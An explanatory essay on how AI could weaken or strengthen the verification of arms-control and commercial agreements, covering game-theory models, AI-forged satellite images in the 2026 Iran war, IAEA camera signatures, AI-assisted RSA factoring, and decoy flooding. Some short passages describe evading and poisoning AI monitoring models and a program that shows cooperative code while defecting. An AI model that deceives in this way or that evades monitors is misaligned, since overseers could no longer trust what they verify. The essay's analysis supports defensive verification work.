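# How AI could weaken or strengthen the verification and enforcement of agreements between states and in markets

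## What keeps an agreement in force when no authority can compel the parties?

States and firms often make agreements that each party could gain by breaking. A government that accepts a limit on missiles can secretly build more, and a supplier paid in advance can ship inferior goods. Inside a country, courts and police can force a party to pay what it owes. Governments have little comparable authority above them. The United Nations Security Council can issue binding decisions and impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Many private deals are also hard to enforce, because the other party lives abroad or because proving a breach would cost more than the breach itself. Such agreements last as long as each party expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. Scholars of international relations call them self-enforcing.

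Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect that expectation. Software that writes, programs and interprets images can help a cheat forge a record and an inspector detect the forgery. It can also make attacks or defences cheaper. How much these effects matter depends on the parties' calculation, which can be made exact with a small model from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do.

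### An arms limit as a repeated game

Suppose two rival states agree to cap their missiles, and each chooses every year whether to comply. If both comply, each gets a payoff of R, a number representing everything it values about the outcome, such as money saved and a lower risk of war. If one secretly builds extra missiles while the other complies, the cheater gets T and the other gets S. If the deal collapses and both arm, each gets P. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Each state then does better that year by cheating, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both cheat than if both comply. If they faced the choice only once, both would cheat, but when they face it every year, a state that cheats risks losing the benefits of future cooperation.

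How much they have to lose depends on two more quantities. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a state values next year's payoff relative to this year's; at δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 9 now. The second quantity, q, is the chance in any given year that the other side detects the cheating. Suppose detection ends cooperation for good, so both states get P from the following year on.

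A year of cheating then brings an extra T − R. With probability q it also costs R − P in every later year. A loss of 1 in every later year, discounted to the present, adds up to δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Restraint pays if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

T − R ≤ q × (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ)

Solving for q gives the lowest chance of detection that keeps the deal alive:

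q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

The condition also applies to a state that plans to keep cheating until it is caught, because it faces the same bet each year.

Suppose T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9. Cheating gains a party 2 this year. If the other side discovers it, the cheat loses 2 in every later year, and since δ/(1 − δ) is 9, those losses are worth 18 today. The agreement therefore holds if the chance of discovery each year is at least 2/18, or about 11%. That is surprisingly low, since a persistent cheat would go nine years, on average, before the other side noticed. Changing one or two of the numbers can change this threshold a lot.

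| Case | T | R | P | δ | Yearly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 11% |
| Cheating pays more | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Punishment hurts less | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 44% |
| The future counts for less | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Cheating pays more and punishment hurts less | 12 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.9 | Over 100% |

AI could shift any of these values. T would rise if AI turned a small hidden programme into a decisive military lead. Forged evidence would lower q, while better analysis of satellite images would raise it. P, the payoff after the deal has collapsed, would rise if AI let a state run an arms race cheaply or replace the trade it lost, and that state would then have less to fear from exposure. Better monitoring alone cannot save the agreement in the bottom row of the table, where cheating is profitable even if detection is certain.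 That agreement fails unless someone reduces the gain from cheating or makes its consequences worse.

The model assumes that nobody ever mistakes an honest party for a cheat. Suppose instead that each year there is a 5% chance that an honest state looks guilty and the deal collapses. Keeping the deal is then worth less, because it may not last, and the detection chance needed in the starting case rises from 11% to about 21%. The model also assumes that punishment lasts forever, although punishment hurts the victim too, and the victim might prefer to restore cooperation. Finally, the model leaves out delays before punishment and shifts in power between the parties.

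The condition also leaves out S, the payoff to the side that keeps the deal while the other breaks it, because it assumes a state is sure of its partner's restraint. Few states are. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) treats fear of that outcome as central to why even states content with what they have arm against each other. Nor can anybody measure T or P for a real missile programme, so the model's percentages are useful only for showing the direction and rough rate of change.

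### From evidence to punishment

The values of q and P depend on four activities. Monitoring collects evidence. Verification uses that evidence to judge whether a party is keeping the agreement. Attribution establishes who committed a violation or an attack. Enforcement imposes costs on the violator or makes the violation impossible to carry out. Attribution is no problem for a missile silo in Siberia, since everyone knows whose it is, but a computer intrusion may have no obvious author. Weaknesses in these activities compound, because a violation must be both detected and attributed before the violator can be punished. If monitors notice half of all violations and can name the culprit in a fifth of those, a violator faces a 10% chance of being identified, just below the 11% needed to sustain the arms limit in the starting case.

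As the formula suggests, imperfect monitoring can still deter. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains that a violator can never be certain that it will escape detection, or for how long, and that overlapping sources of information add to this uncertainty. The handbook also states that verification does little to stop a state that doesn't mind getting caught.

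States can enforce an agreement with very few institutions. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, describe a series of nuclear treaties that created no independent body to collect data, settle disputes or compel anyone. Each government monitored the other, drew its own conclusions and took complaints to a joint commission. If talks failed, it could leave the treaty, which is the collapse to P in the model. Negotiators wanted to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond, rather than catch every violation.

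A case that Podvig and Woolf recount shows how much room this leaves for politics. In the early 1980s the United States spotted the Soviet Union building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed early-warning radars only on the periphery of a country's territory, facing outward, so that they could not guide interceptors across its interior. Soviet officials answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and they offered a reading of "periphery" that would have made the site legal. Although the radar was of little use for missile defence, Washington pursued the matter from 1983, both because the breach cast doubt on Soviet conduct under other treaties and because the accusation was useful to an administration defending its own missile-defence plans. Moscow eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance, but resolving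 the dispute had been harder than finding the radar.

Monitoring usually begins with each party declaring the weapons and sites that the treaty covers. Inspectors then compare these declarations with what they see. Routine inspections follow a schedule, so the host has time to prepare, while short-notice inspections leave less time to hide anything. A challenge inspection follows an accusation, and states argue hard over who may block one. Under some treaties it goes ahead unless a governing body votes to stop it, while others require a vote in favour. According to UNIDIR, states have seldom used challenge inspections.

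States do much of their verification remotely, using "national technical means", which are their own satellites and other sensors. Treaty partners can make these work better. The START treaties, which cut long-range nuclear forces, required each side to open the roofs of its missile silos on request so that the other's satellites could count what was inside. A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because a single missile anywhere proves a violation. This is partly why negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles settled on zero. The treaty also let inspectors X-ray missile canisters, but only at a resolution too coarse to show design details, because inspections that prove compliance can also expose secrets.

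The host may also tamper with cameras and sensors that inspectors leave behind. A physical seal shows whether anyone has opened the casing. To detect changes to the data, engineers use a cryptographic hash function, which converts a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. Changing one pixel of an image produces a completely different hash, and for the functions in standard use, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. An inspector who received the hash on the day of the recording can hash the file again a year later and compare the two to see whether the file has changed.

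A digital signature also shows which camera a record came from. The camera holds a secret number, its private key, and combines it with the record's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. If every record also contains the hash of the one before it, removing or swapping a record in the middle breaks the links that follow. Such records are tamper-evident, meaning that people can still alter them but the alteration shows. A valid signature does not show that the scene in front of the camera was genuine, and it cannot be trusted if someone has stolen the private key.

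### Reputation and courts in markets

Firms have more help than states in enforcing agreements. A court can seize a defaulter's assets, and auditors, who check a company's books on behalf of outsiders, do much of what inspectors do under a treaty. Much of commerce still depends on sellers' fear that a cheated customer will not come back and will warn others. The threat of lost sales deters cheating in repeat business, much as the threat of an arms race does under an arms limit. Reputation can also deter cheating between parties who deal with each other only once, provided that others hear about it.

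*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) examines how to sustain honest trade when news of a trader's conduct does not spread by itself. Its setting is the medieval fairs of Champagne, in France, where merchants from distant cities might trade once and never meet again. In the model, cheating an honest partner earns more than trading honestly. If traders never meet twice and know nothing of a new partner's past, all of them cheat. Honest trade returns once a judge keeps records, even if the judge has no power to seize anything.

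Under this scheme, each merchant pays the judge a fee before a deal to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment on record. If both have asked and neither has one, they trade honestly. A merchant whose partner cheats can then complain, at a further cost, and the judge awards damages. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the refusal goes on the record, and later partners will not deal honestly with him. The judge hears complaints only from merchants who paid for the inquiry, which gives each merchant a reason of his own to check. Without that rule, each would rather leave the expense to others, because checking deters cheats for everyone's benefit.

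For this to work, damages must cost a cheat at least as much as he gained and cover the victim's cost of complaining. They must also cost no more than the future trade the cheat would lose by refusing to pay. Milgrom and colleagues give an example close to the limit. If an honest deal earns 1 unit of profit, cheating earns 7, the inquiry costs a third of a unit, a complaint costs 3 units, and half of any assets handed over in settlement are lost. At a discount factor of 0.9, honesty just barely survives, because future trade is worth two-thirds of a unit per period times 9, or 6 units, which equals the extra gain from cheating.

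The account is doubtful as history. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, reexamined the evidence and found public courts throughout. The counts of Champagne judged merchants' disputes through their own officials, and by the 1260s the wardens of the fairs could confiscate goods, levy fines and imprison people. This does not affect the algebra, but the fairs no longer serve as proof that private record-keeping can enforce agreements on its own. The counts also relied on exclusion where their own power did not reach. After men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed merchants in Italy in 1242–3, the count threatened to shut all Piacenzan merchants out of his fairs unless the victims were compensated. Such threats and records work only against someone who cannot return under another name.

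### Offence, defence and bargaining

Weapons technology directly affects the payoffs in the arms-limit model. Jervis defines the offence as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. He divides this offence-defence balance into two questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defences to offset a dollar of attacking forces, and the answer drives arms races. The second is whether a state with given forces does better to strike or to wait, which determines how dangerous a crisis becomes.

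An offensive advantage changes several terms of the model in ways that make cooperation harder. Secret preparations can win a war, so T goes up. The victim of cheating may lose everything, so S goes down, and a state in that position cannot safely wait for clear evidence before it reacts. Jervis's main example is 1914. European governments had concluded from Bismarck's quick victories that the next war would be short and that whoever attacked would win it. They recruited allies in advance, responded sharply to each other's arms budgets and, once war looked likely, felt strong pressure to move first. The fighting, with its trenches and machine guns, then showed that defenders had held the advantage all along. The governments' belief in an offensive advantage had these effects even though it was false, and a false belief that AI favours attackers could presumably do the same.

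According to Jervis, inspection helps states that would cooperate if they trusted the other side to do the same, although even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a peaceful neighbour will stay peaceful. Breaking one large exchange into many small ones also helps. In the starting case, a state that could cheat on only a tenth of the deal before the other side checked would gain 0.2 and still risk losing 18, so a detection chance of about 1% would be enough to deter it.

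Whether states fare steadily worse as attack gets easier is disputed. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states choosing how much to arm and whether to attack, and their welfare falls and then partly recovers as offence gains the advantage. But states still do best in the model when defence is strong, and war is likely when attack is easiest, so the result offers little comfort to anyone trying to preserve a treaty.

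*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models bargaining and enforcement in sequence: states first hold out for the terms they prefer, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma over the terms they got. Its enforcement condition resembles the one above, but with a lag before detection instead of a yearly chance of it. If the parties expect that no version of the deal would be enforceable, they have no reason to bargain seriously. Existing treaties therefore come mostly from fields where checking already looked feasible, so their good record is weak evidence about fields where nobody has tried. Technology can change which agreements can be checked. Fearon mentions satellites, which made new arms treaties possible.

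Fearon's less expected result is that a state that cares about the future, though less tempted to cheat, has more reason to haggle, because it will benefit from better terms for longer. In his model, when the parties do not settle at once, the expected delay is inversely proportional to the rate at which they discount the future, so a tenth of the rate means ten times the delay. Lopsided terms also give the party with the worse share more to gain by reneging later.

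Governments may also not want a deal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argued that leaders of the major powers had not seen the lack of arms control as harmful enough to worry about, and that this problem came before the question of how to enforce an agreement. In the model's terms, they saw little difference between R and P, which gives them less reason to sign an agreement and less reason to fear losing it afterwards.

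*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies this body of theory to AI. It draws on the prisoner's dilemma, on Jervis and on Fearon's work about why rational states go to war. It covers how powerful AI systems, or people relying on them, might fail to cooperate, and how AI might change the parties' ability to make promises that others can believe. One possibility with no close human equivalent is that two computer programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this works if each program cooperates when the other's code is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. Neither owner can gain by submitting a different program, because the other's program would then cheat. This requires no repeated play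 and no way to catch cheats afterwards, but the code that a party shows must be the code that controls what its machine does. Clifton points out that a robot's program could return "cooperate" while the robot pressed the other button.

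## Can AI fake or hide the evidence that inspectors rely on?

A robot that displays cooperative code while pressing the other button is an extreme case of an old problem in verification. Inspectors rarely see a violation happen, so they have to judge from evidence that has passed through several steps. A sensor records a site, the record goes to an analyst or an archive, software or a person interprets it, and somebody decides whether the agreement still holds. AI gives a cheat new ways to interfere at different steps, so a defence that works well against one kind of interference can be useless against another.

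| Threat | Step that fails | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Forged evidence offered to the public | No sensor ever recorded the scene, and the audience cannot tell | Signed originals from the satellite's operator, comparison with other satellites' images |
| Forged records fed to an inspector | Someone swaps the record between the sensor and the inspector | Signatures made inside a tamper-evident device, physical seals, inspectors' visits |
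| Real activity disguised from automated analysis | Software misreads a genuine record | Several kinds of sensor, human review, samples taken on site |
| More false material than analysts can check | Reviewers never reach the real violation | A second, independent sensor to filter alerts, signed originals, inspection of the sites that remain |

### Invented satellite pictures in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Within ten days the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, had posted before-and-after satellite pictures that it said showed an American radar in Qatar completely destroyed. Chopra (2026), in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, reported that researchers found the "after" picture was an AI-altered copy of a Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain, taken the previous year. A row of cars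 was in the same position in both images. The fake still drew millions of views in several languages.

Another picture purported to show that American or Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft while Iran moved its real planes elsewhere. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, noticed that the coordinates in the image were gibberish. The news agency AFP also detected SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies images made with Google's AI tools.

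The *New York Times* counted more than 110 distinct AI-made images and videos about the war in two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Editors at *Der Spiegel* published several pictures in its Iran coverage that were very likely AI-generated, then removed them. The pictures had reached German image databases from an agency called SalamPix, through a French agency. An Iranian photographer admitted passing on images from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labelling them.

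Some ways of catching the satellite fakes are more dependable than others. Gibberish coordinates expose only careless forgers. A SynthID watermark shows that somebody used Google's tools, but a forger can choose another generator, so a missing watermark doesn't show that an image is genuine. Comparing an image with a recent, genuine picture of the same place can expose even a flawless fake. Vantor, an American satellite company formerly called Maxar, did this after militants attacked the airport at Niamey, in Niger. Pictures online appeared to show the main civilian terminal on fire, and Vantor's own imagery helped confirm that they were fake and almost certainly AI-generated.

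### When the real pictures disappear

Outsiders can only make that comparison if they can see the real picture. American companies were cutting off access to real pictures in the same weeks that the fakes were spreading.

Much of the satellite imagery had come from Planet Labs, a Californian company whose more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the world's land once a day. After a missile killed about 175 people at a girls' school in Minab on the first day of the war, journalists used such pictures to conclude that an American Tomahawk was probably responsible. President Trump denied it. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) cites news reports that a US military investigation later agreed with the journalists.

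On 6 March Planet put a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Four days later, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reported that the hold had grown to two weeks and now covered all of Iran. Planet and Vantor both said at the time that no government had ordered their restrictions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. On 4 April Planet announced that it would withhold images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely. It said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so (Shakil, 2026). Planet backdated the cut-off to 8 March and released images taken after that date case by case. Vantor continued to attribute its own limits to company policy.

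It is not entirely clear whether the blackout has ended, or when. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), from late November, describes the restoration as partial and access as restricted for much of the year. The restrictions had also spread to Gaza and Lebanon. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) notes that the affected areas include some where the United States has no forces officially stationed.

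The blackout probably did little to stop Iran from using satellite images to target American troops, as officials reasonably feared it would. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reported in May that there was no evidence of Iranian forces using any American company's images. Iran also had other sources. Its Revolutionary Guards had bought a Chinese-built imaging satellite in September 2024, according to Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit*. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that foreign competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the places that American firms had stopped showing. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay already solved the targeting problem and that he was not sure the indefinite hold did.

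People trying to check claims lost the most, though they found some substitutes. Iran published satellite images of more than a hundred strikes on sites that the United States and its partners controlled. Because Iran had a stake in the matter and released the images during a propaganda campaign, *Washington Post* reporters compared them with the last high-resolution Planet pictures and with newer, coarser ones from Copernicus, Europe's public Earth-observation programme, and found them consistent. Using the Iranian images and older Planet pictures, the reporters counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. Evan Hill, one of the reporters, said that up-to-date Planet images would have allowed more precision and full confidence that the Iranian ones were legitimate.

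Copernicus also provides radar data, which the investigative group Bellingcat used to map damage across Iran and the Gulf. According to Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026), careful analysis can sometimes extract as much from these public images as from commercial ones, and the Copernicus satellites pass more often. Coarse images are much less useful for identifying the type of building hit or the weapon used. Old high-resolution images can show that a forger copied an earlier scene, as with the parked cars, but not what stands at the site today.

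A government request caused the indefinite blackout, and AI had no part in it. But the blackout helped the people who posted the fakes, because outsiders had lost the best way to disprove them.

### Would such a picture fool a treaty partner?

The Iran case is weaker evidence about treaties than it may appear, because the United States and Russia watch each other's missile fields with their own satellites. A picture on social media does not enter that data. To mislead the analysts, a forger would have to interfere with the satellite, its data link or the scene on the ground.

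Many governments have no such satellites. They buy images, as do researchers and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency acquired 556 satellite images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. A forgery on X poses little risk to an inspectorate that orders its images directly from an operator, but losing that supplier poses more. Abdel-Ghani lists the monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme among the work that the 2026 restrictions hindered.

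Some of the IAEA's investigations of undeclared nuclear activity began with information from third parties, which can also be forged. Parada and colleagues warn that a state could forge satellite images to incriminate another state or to hide its own activities. The IAEA assesses such material before relying on it, so a forged tip seems more likely to waste the agency's time than to lead it to a false conclusion.

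A government that knows the truth may still have to persuade allies to join sanctions, and its best evidence may be secret. *Deepfake Geospatial Information* (Glaser, 2023) reproduces an *Economist* article with an early example. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John Kennedy accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles. Eisenhower had strong evidence from spy satellites that this was false, but he kept quiet to protect the source. Commercial satellite imagery has since eased this problem. In 2021 Decker Eveleth, a student, searched satellite pictures of western China and found 120 missile silos under construction in the Gobi desert.

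Public forgery threatens this second use of evidence. If people come to suspect every satellite picture, a government caught building silos can claim that the real pictures are AI-made. In the arms-limit model, a rival with its own satellites would still detect the violation with the same probability q, but the violator could expect a milder punishment.

Glaser proposes marking real pictures as well as synthetic ones. He argues that watermarks on AI-made images are easy to add but don't address some of the main worries about misinformation. A forger will use a tool that adds none. If satellite operators and camera makers also signed every genuine image, a missing signature would be grounds for doubt. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group led by Adobe whose members include Microsoft, Canon and Nikon, is working on a common standard for such records of origin.

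A missing signature will mean little until nearly everyone uses the standard. Even a valid signature doesn't prove that the owner left its own picture unaltered. Parada and colleagues describe a Swedish state agency that hid a government organisation's headquarters on aerial photographs by covering the buildings with images of trees and fields. If the agency had signed those photographs, the signatures would have been valid. Only a visit or a picture from someone else's camera would have revealed the buildings.

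### How nuclear inspectors authenticate their data

Feeding the IAEA false camera footage is harder than posting false footage on X. The agency's safeguards (inspections, seals, cameras and nuclear accounting) have to work inside plants run by the inspected state or its companies, where equipment may sit for months between visits. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) therefore lists authenticity as a basic requirement for such devices, meaning that inspectors must be able to recognise falsified data.

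*Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) reports that the agency had more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals in place around the world at the time. Each current camera sits in a housing that reveals attempts to open it. Inside, a further protected core contains the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the cryptographic secrets, and three layers of cryptography keep the data authentic and confidential. The camera takes a still picture at set intervals, which range from one second to ten minutes or more. Software picks out movement, and inspectors compare the images with the operations the plant reported.

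Better image generators do little to weaken this arrangement. AI can generate a convincing image of a spent nuclear fuel pond, but it cannot sign the image without the camera's private key. The key is stored in the same protected core as the sensor, so the host has no exposed cable where it could swap the image before the camera signs it.

Seals apply a similar idea to physical objects. The most common type in 2016 was a metal cap with unique markings on its inner surfaces. The agency records these markings before issuing the seal, and inspectors return the seal to headquarters after use to check that the markings still match. Another type, the COBRA seal, holds the ends of a fibre-optic cable with many cores. Closing the seal cuts some of the cores at random, so light shone through the cable forms a random pattern. An inspector photographs the pattern at installation and again at the next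 visit. To replace the seal without detection, a host would have to reproduce the same cuts.

In principle, a host could still place a screen showing an AI-generated view of an undisturbed storeroom in front of the lens, and the signature would not reveal it. The IAEA protects against this mainly by measuring the same event in more than one way. It reads radiation data alongside the pictures, so an operator who secretly moved spent fuel would have to fake the view and also keep the neutron and gamma readings consistent with it.

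Inspectors also collect physical evidence. They wipe surfaces in a plant with clean cotton cloths and send them to a laboratory. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, a particle of natural uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about ten billion uranium atoms, and instruments can measure the main isotopes in a particle that small. The proportions of these isotopes show whether someone has enriched the uranium. AI does not help a host scrub the room or refuse entry, though the host can still do either.

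### Signatures can expire

All this assumes that nobody can work out a private key from the public one, which becomes less safe to assume over time. RSA, a common method for making digital signatures, uses a public number that is the product of two large secret primes. The primes are harder to find when the public number is longer, but anyone who finds them can compute the private key and sign anything.

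From 2020, the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number was 829 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that the record was broken twice that month. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's AI coding agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used otherwise idle machines. Factoring a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, according to the standard formula for the number field sieve, the usual method for such numbers. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of these processors.

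In November Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found within weeks. *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (Digg, November 2026) describes one as a way past older protections on digital signatures. The other concerns factoring 1,024-bit keys in bulk.

For an arms agreement, the danger is mostly to archives. Suppose a plant stores ten years of signed camera records and an inspector asks for them after a dispute. If the host has broken the old key by then, it can create new pictures, backdate them and sign them, and every signature will pass. Linking each record to the one before does not help if the host can rebuild the whole chain. The inspector can detect the forgery if he already holds a copy of the records or a hash made at the time. An archive can also re-sign the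 records with a stronger key before the old one becomes breakable, which preserves proof that they existed by then.

Neither result shows that any IAEA camera depends on a 1,024-bit key, but safeguards equipment stays in service long enough for the general problem to matter. In *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016) explain that the agency's cameras were designed around 2007 and entered use in 2010. They expected the agency to need replacements from 2025, each of which would have to run for at least ten years and withstand the attacks of the 2030s. *Quantum Information Science And Its Implications For International Safeguards*, by researchers at the American laboratories Argonne and Sandia, assesses a related threat: whether quantum computers could break the encryption that the IAEA prescribes for its instruments.

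### Hiding real activity from the software

A cheat may not need to forge anything if it can make software misread a genuine image. This matters more as inspectorates use software for more of their initial review, which they have good reasons to do. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), the summary of a workshop with 30 outside experts, reports that AI already saves effort in reviewing surveillance footage and finding relevant material in open sources. Parada and colleagues consider satellite image analysis one of the most achievable near-term uses. Software can compare images of a site from different dates and flag undeclared new construction. It can also look for signs of manipulation and give analysts a second opinion.

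*An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (He, 2025) describes how an opponent might exploit such tools. In evasion, the opponent alters the scene or the image so that a trained model misclassifies it, even though a person might see nothing odd. In data poisoning, the opponent plants misleading examples in the model's training data so that it later makes the mistake the opponent wants. An opponent might also extract information about the training data, or copy the model itself and rehearse attacks on the copy. The paper bases its argument on the known susceptibility of AI models to these techniques, but it treats their use against arms control as a set of scenarios and gives no example of a treaty violation that escaped detection this way.

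AI models for nuclear monitoring may be easier to poison than most because their training data is scarce. Secret weapons plants are few, pictures of them are often sensitive, and Parada and colleagues point out that labelling the pictures takes expert time. In a small collection, each planted example has more influence. To add training data, Glaser and his collaborators used a game engine to lay out fictitious nuclear plants and an image generator to make the results look like satellite photographs. A forger could presumably use the same method. The IAEA workshop recommended experimenting with synthetic data while testing whether it helps under real conditions.

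If an evasion succeeds, the software raises no alert, so inspectors who review only alerts will never discover it. They would also have to check a random sample of the images the software cleared. Using different kinds of sensor makes evasion harder, because a pattern that confuses a model trained on ordinary photographs may not change a radar echo. Some satellites can also detect vapour from cooling towers or warm water leaving a plant, which analysts can use to estimate how much nuclear material the plant is using or producing. Hiding the vapour or warm water would mean changing how the plant runs.

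The IAEA workshop concluded in January 2025 that AI could not replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but part of the reasoning does not depend on their ability. The agency wants people to remain in control of its findings because it has to defend them to the states it inspects.

### Burying the violation

Even accurate software that no one has tampered with can give inspectors more alerts than they can follow up. Suppose it monitors 10,000 sites, 5 of which hide a violation, and it flags 99% of violations and 1% of compliant sites. On average, it will flag about 5 sites with violations and about 100 without. About 95% of its alerts will be wrong because compliant sites are so much more common. An alert can therefore justify a closer look at a site, but it is weak grounds for an accusation.

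A cheat can make this worse by adding decoys. The table assumes that every decoy sets off an alert, that inspectors can examine 105 randomly chosen alerts a year, and that they recognise every violation they examine.

| Decoys | Alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Chance that inspectors catch a given violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 4.7% | 99% |
| 300 | 405 | 1.2% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1,105 | 0.4% | 9% |

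With 1,000 decoys, the chance of catching a given violation falls below the 11% needed to sustain the arms limit in the starting case, even though the software works as well as before. Reducing the false-alarm rate on ordinary sites to 0.1% would not solve the problem, because inspectors would face only 15 alerts without decoys but still more than 1,000 with them.

A second sensor helps much more if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose radar with the same error rates re-examines all 1,105 alerts and is no more likely to flag a decoy built for cameras than any other innocent site. About 16 alerts remain, 5 of them real, and the chance of catching a violation is 98%. Inspectors could visit all of those sites if the agreement allows it. The cheat would then need decoys that also fool radar, and each would cost more to build.

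Decoys that exist only as files are far cheaper. Someone could send the IAEA 1,000 false tips, each with its own AI-made satellite picture, for very little money. If the agency bought one new image to check each tip, it would need more than half as many images as it acquired in all of 2023. It has tested software that ranks incoming documents by relevance, but a forger will write tips to look relevant. If the agency asked each informant for an original image signed by the satellite's operator, it could set aside most of the forgeries before buying anything, but this would also slow down honest informants who had only a screenshot.

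## Can better AI surveillance make agreements harder to reach?

Most remedies for forgery and decoys let inspectors see more, through a second sensor, a new image or a visit to the site. A state that is keeping an agreement may still refuse these remedies, because inspectors who see enough to confirm its compliance may also learn how to attack the state.

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit, and each visit was also a chance to spy. The talks failed. That year's test-ban treaty left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections, according to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American website on defence policy.

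### A floor and a ceiling for monitoring

Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this transparency-security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Two states bargain over a dispute. One could arm, and the other watches it and can respond by arming itself, imposing sanctions or attacking. In each round, the watching state makes an offer. The other state decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest secretly in weapons. The investment costs money and may fail, but if it succeeds, the state can demand better terms.

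A deal saves both sides the cost of arming and of responding to it. The watching state uses part of the savings to reward restraint, and it withdraws the reward if it catches the other cheating. This works only if the chance of detection is above a certain floor, as in the arms-limit model. The floor is higher if a cheat could build the weapons quickly or if they would shift the balance of power a lot. Holding a technically skilled state to a hundred nuclear weapons therefore takes less monitoring than holding it to zero, where a few hidden bombs would matter much more. This partly offsets the advantage of a total ban, which is easier to check.

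If the watching state's own spies and satellites provide at least the minimum monitoring a deal needs (the floor), the two states can make a "closed" deal without inspections. Otherwise they need an "open" deal, in which the watched state lets monitors in. An open deal also has a ceiling on monitoring, because the more the monitors learn, the more the watching state could gain by attacking or arming. Above the ceiling, it would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. An open deal is therefore possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling.

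In the starting case of the arms-limit model, the floor is 11%, and keeping the deal forever is worth 30 to each state (3 a year, with a discount factor of 0.9). Suppose that an attack would be worth 20 to the watching state if inspections revealed no secrets, and that each percentage point of detection adds a fixed amount to that value.

| What inspections reveal | Value added to an attack per point of detection | Floor | Ceiling | Is a deal possible? |
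|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few secrets | 0.2 | 11% | 50% | Yes |
| Some secrets | 0.4 | 11% | 25% | Yes |
| Many secrets | 1 | 11% | 10% | No |
| Some secrets, and cheating pays more | 0.4 | 50% | 25% | No |

In the full model, the states can also divide the deal's benefits unequally, and the watched state can expel the monitors and arm openly. The ceiling therefore depends on both sides' alternatives to the deal.

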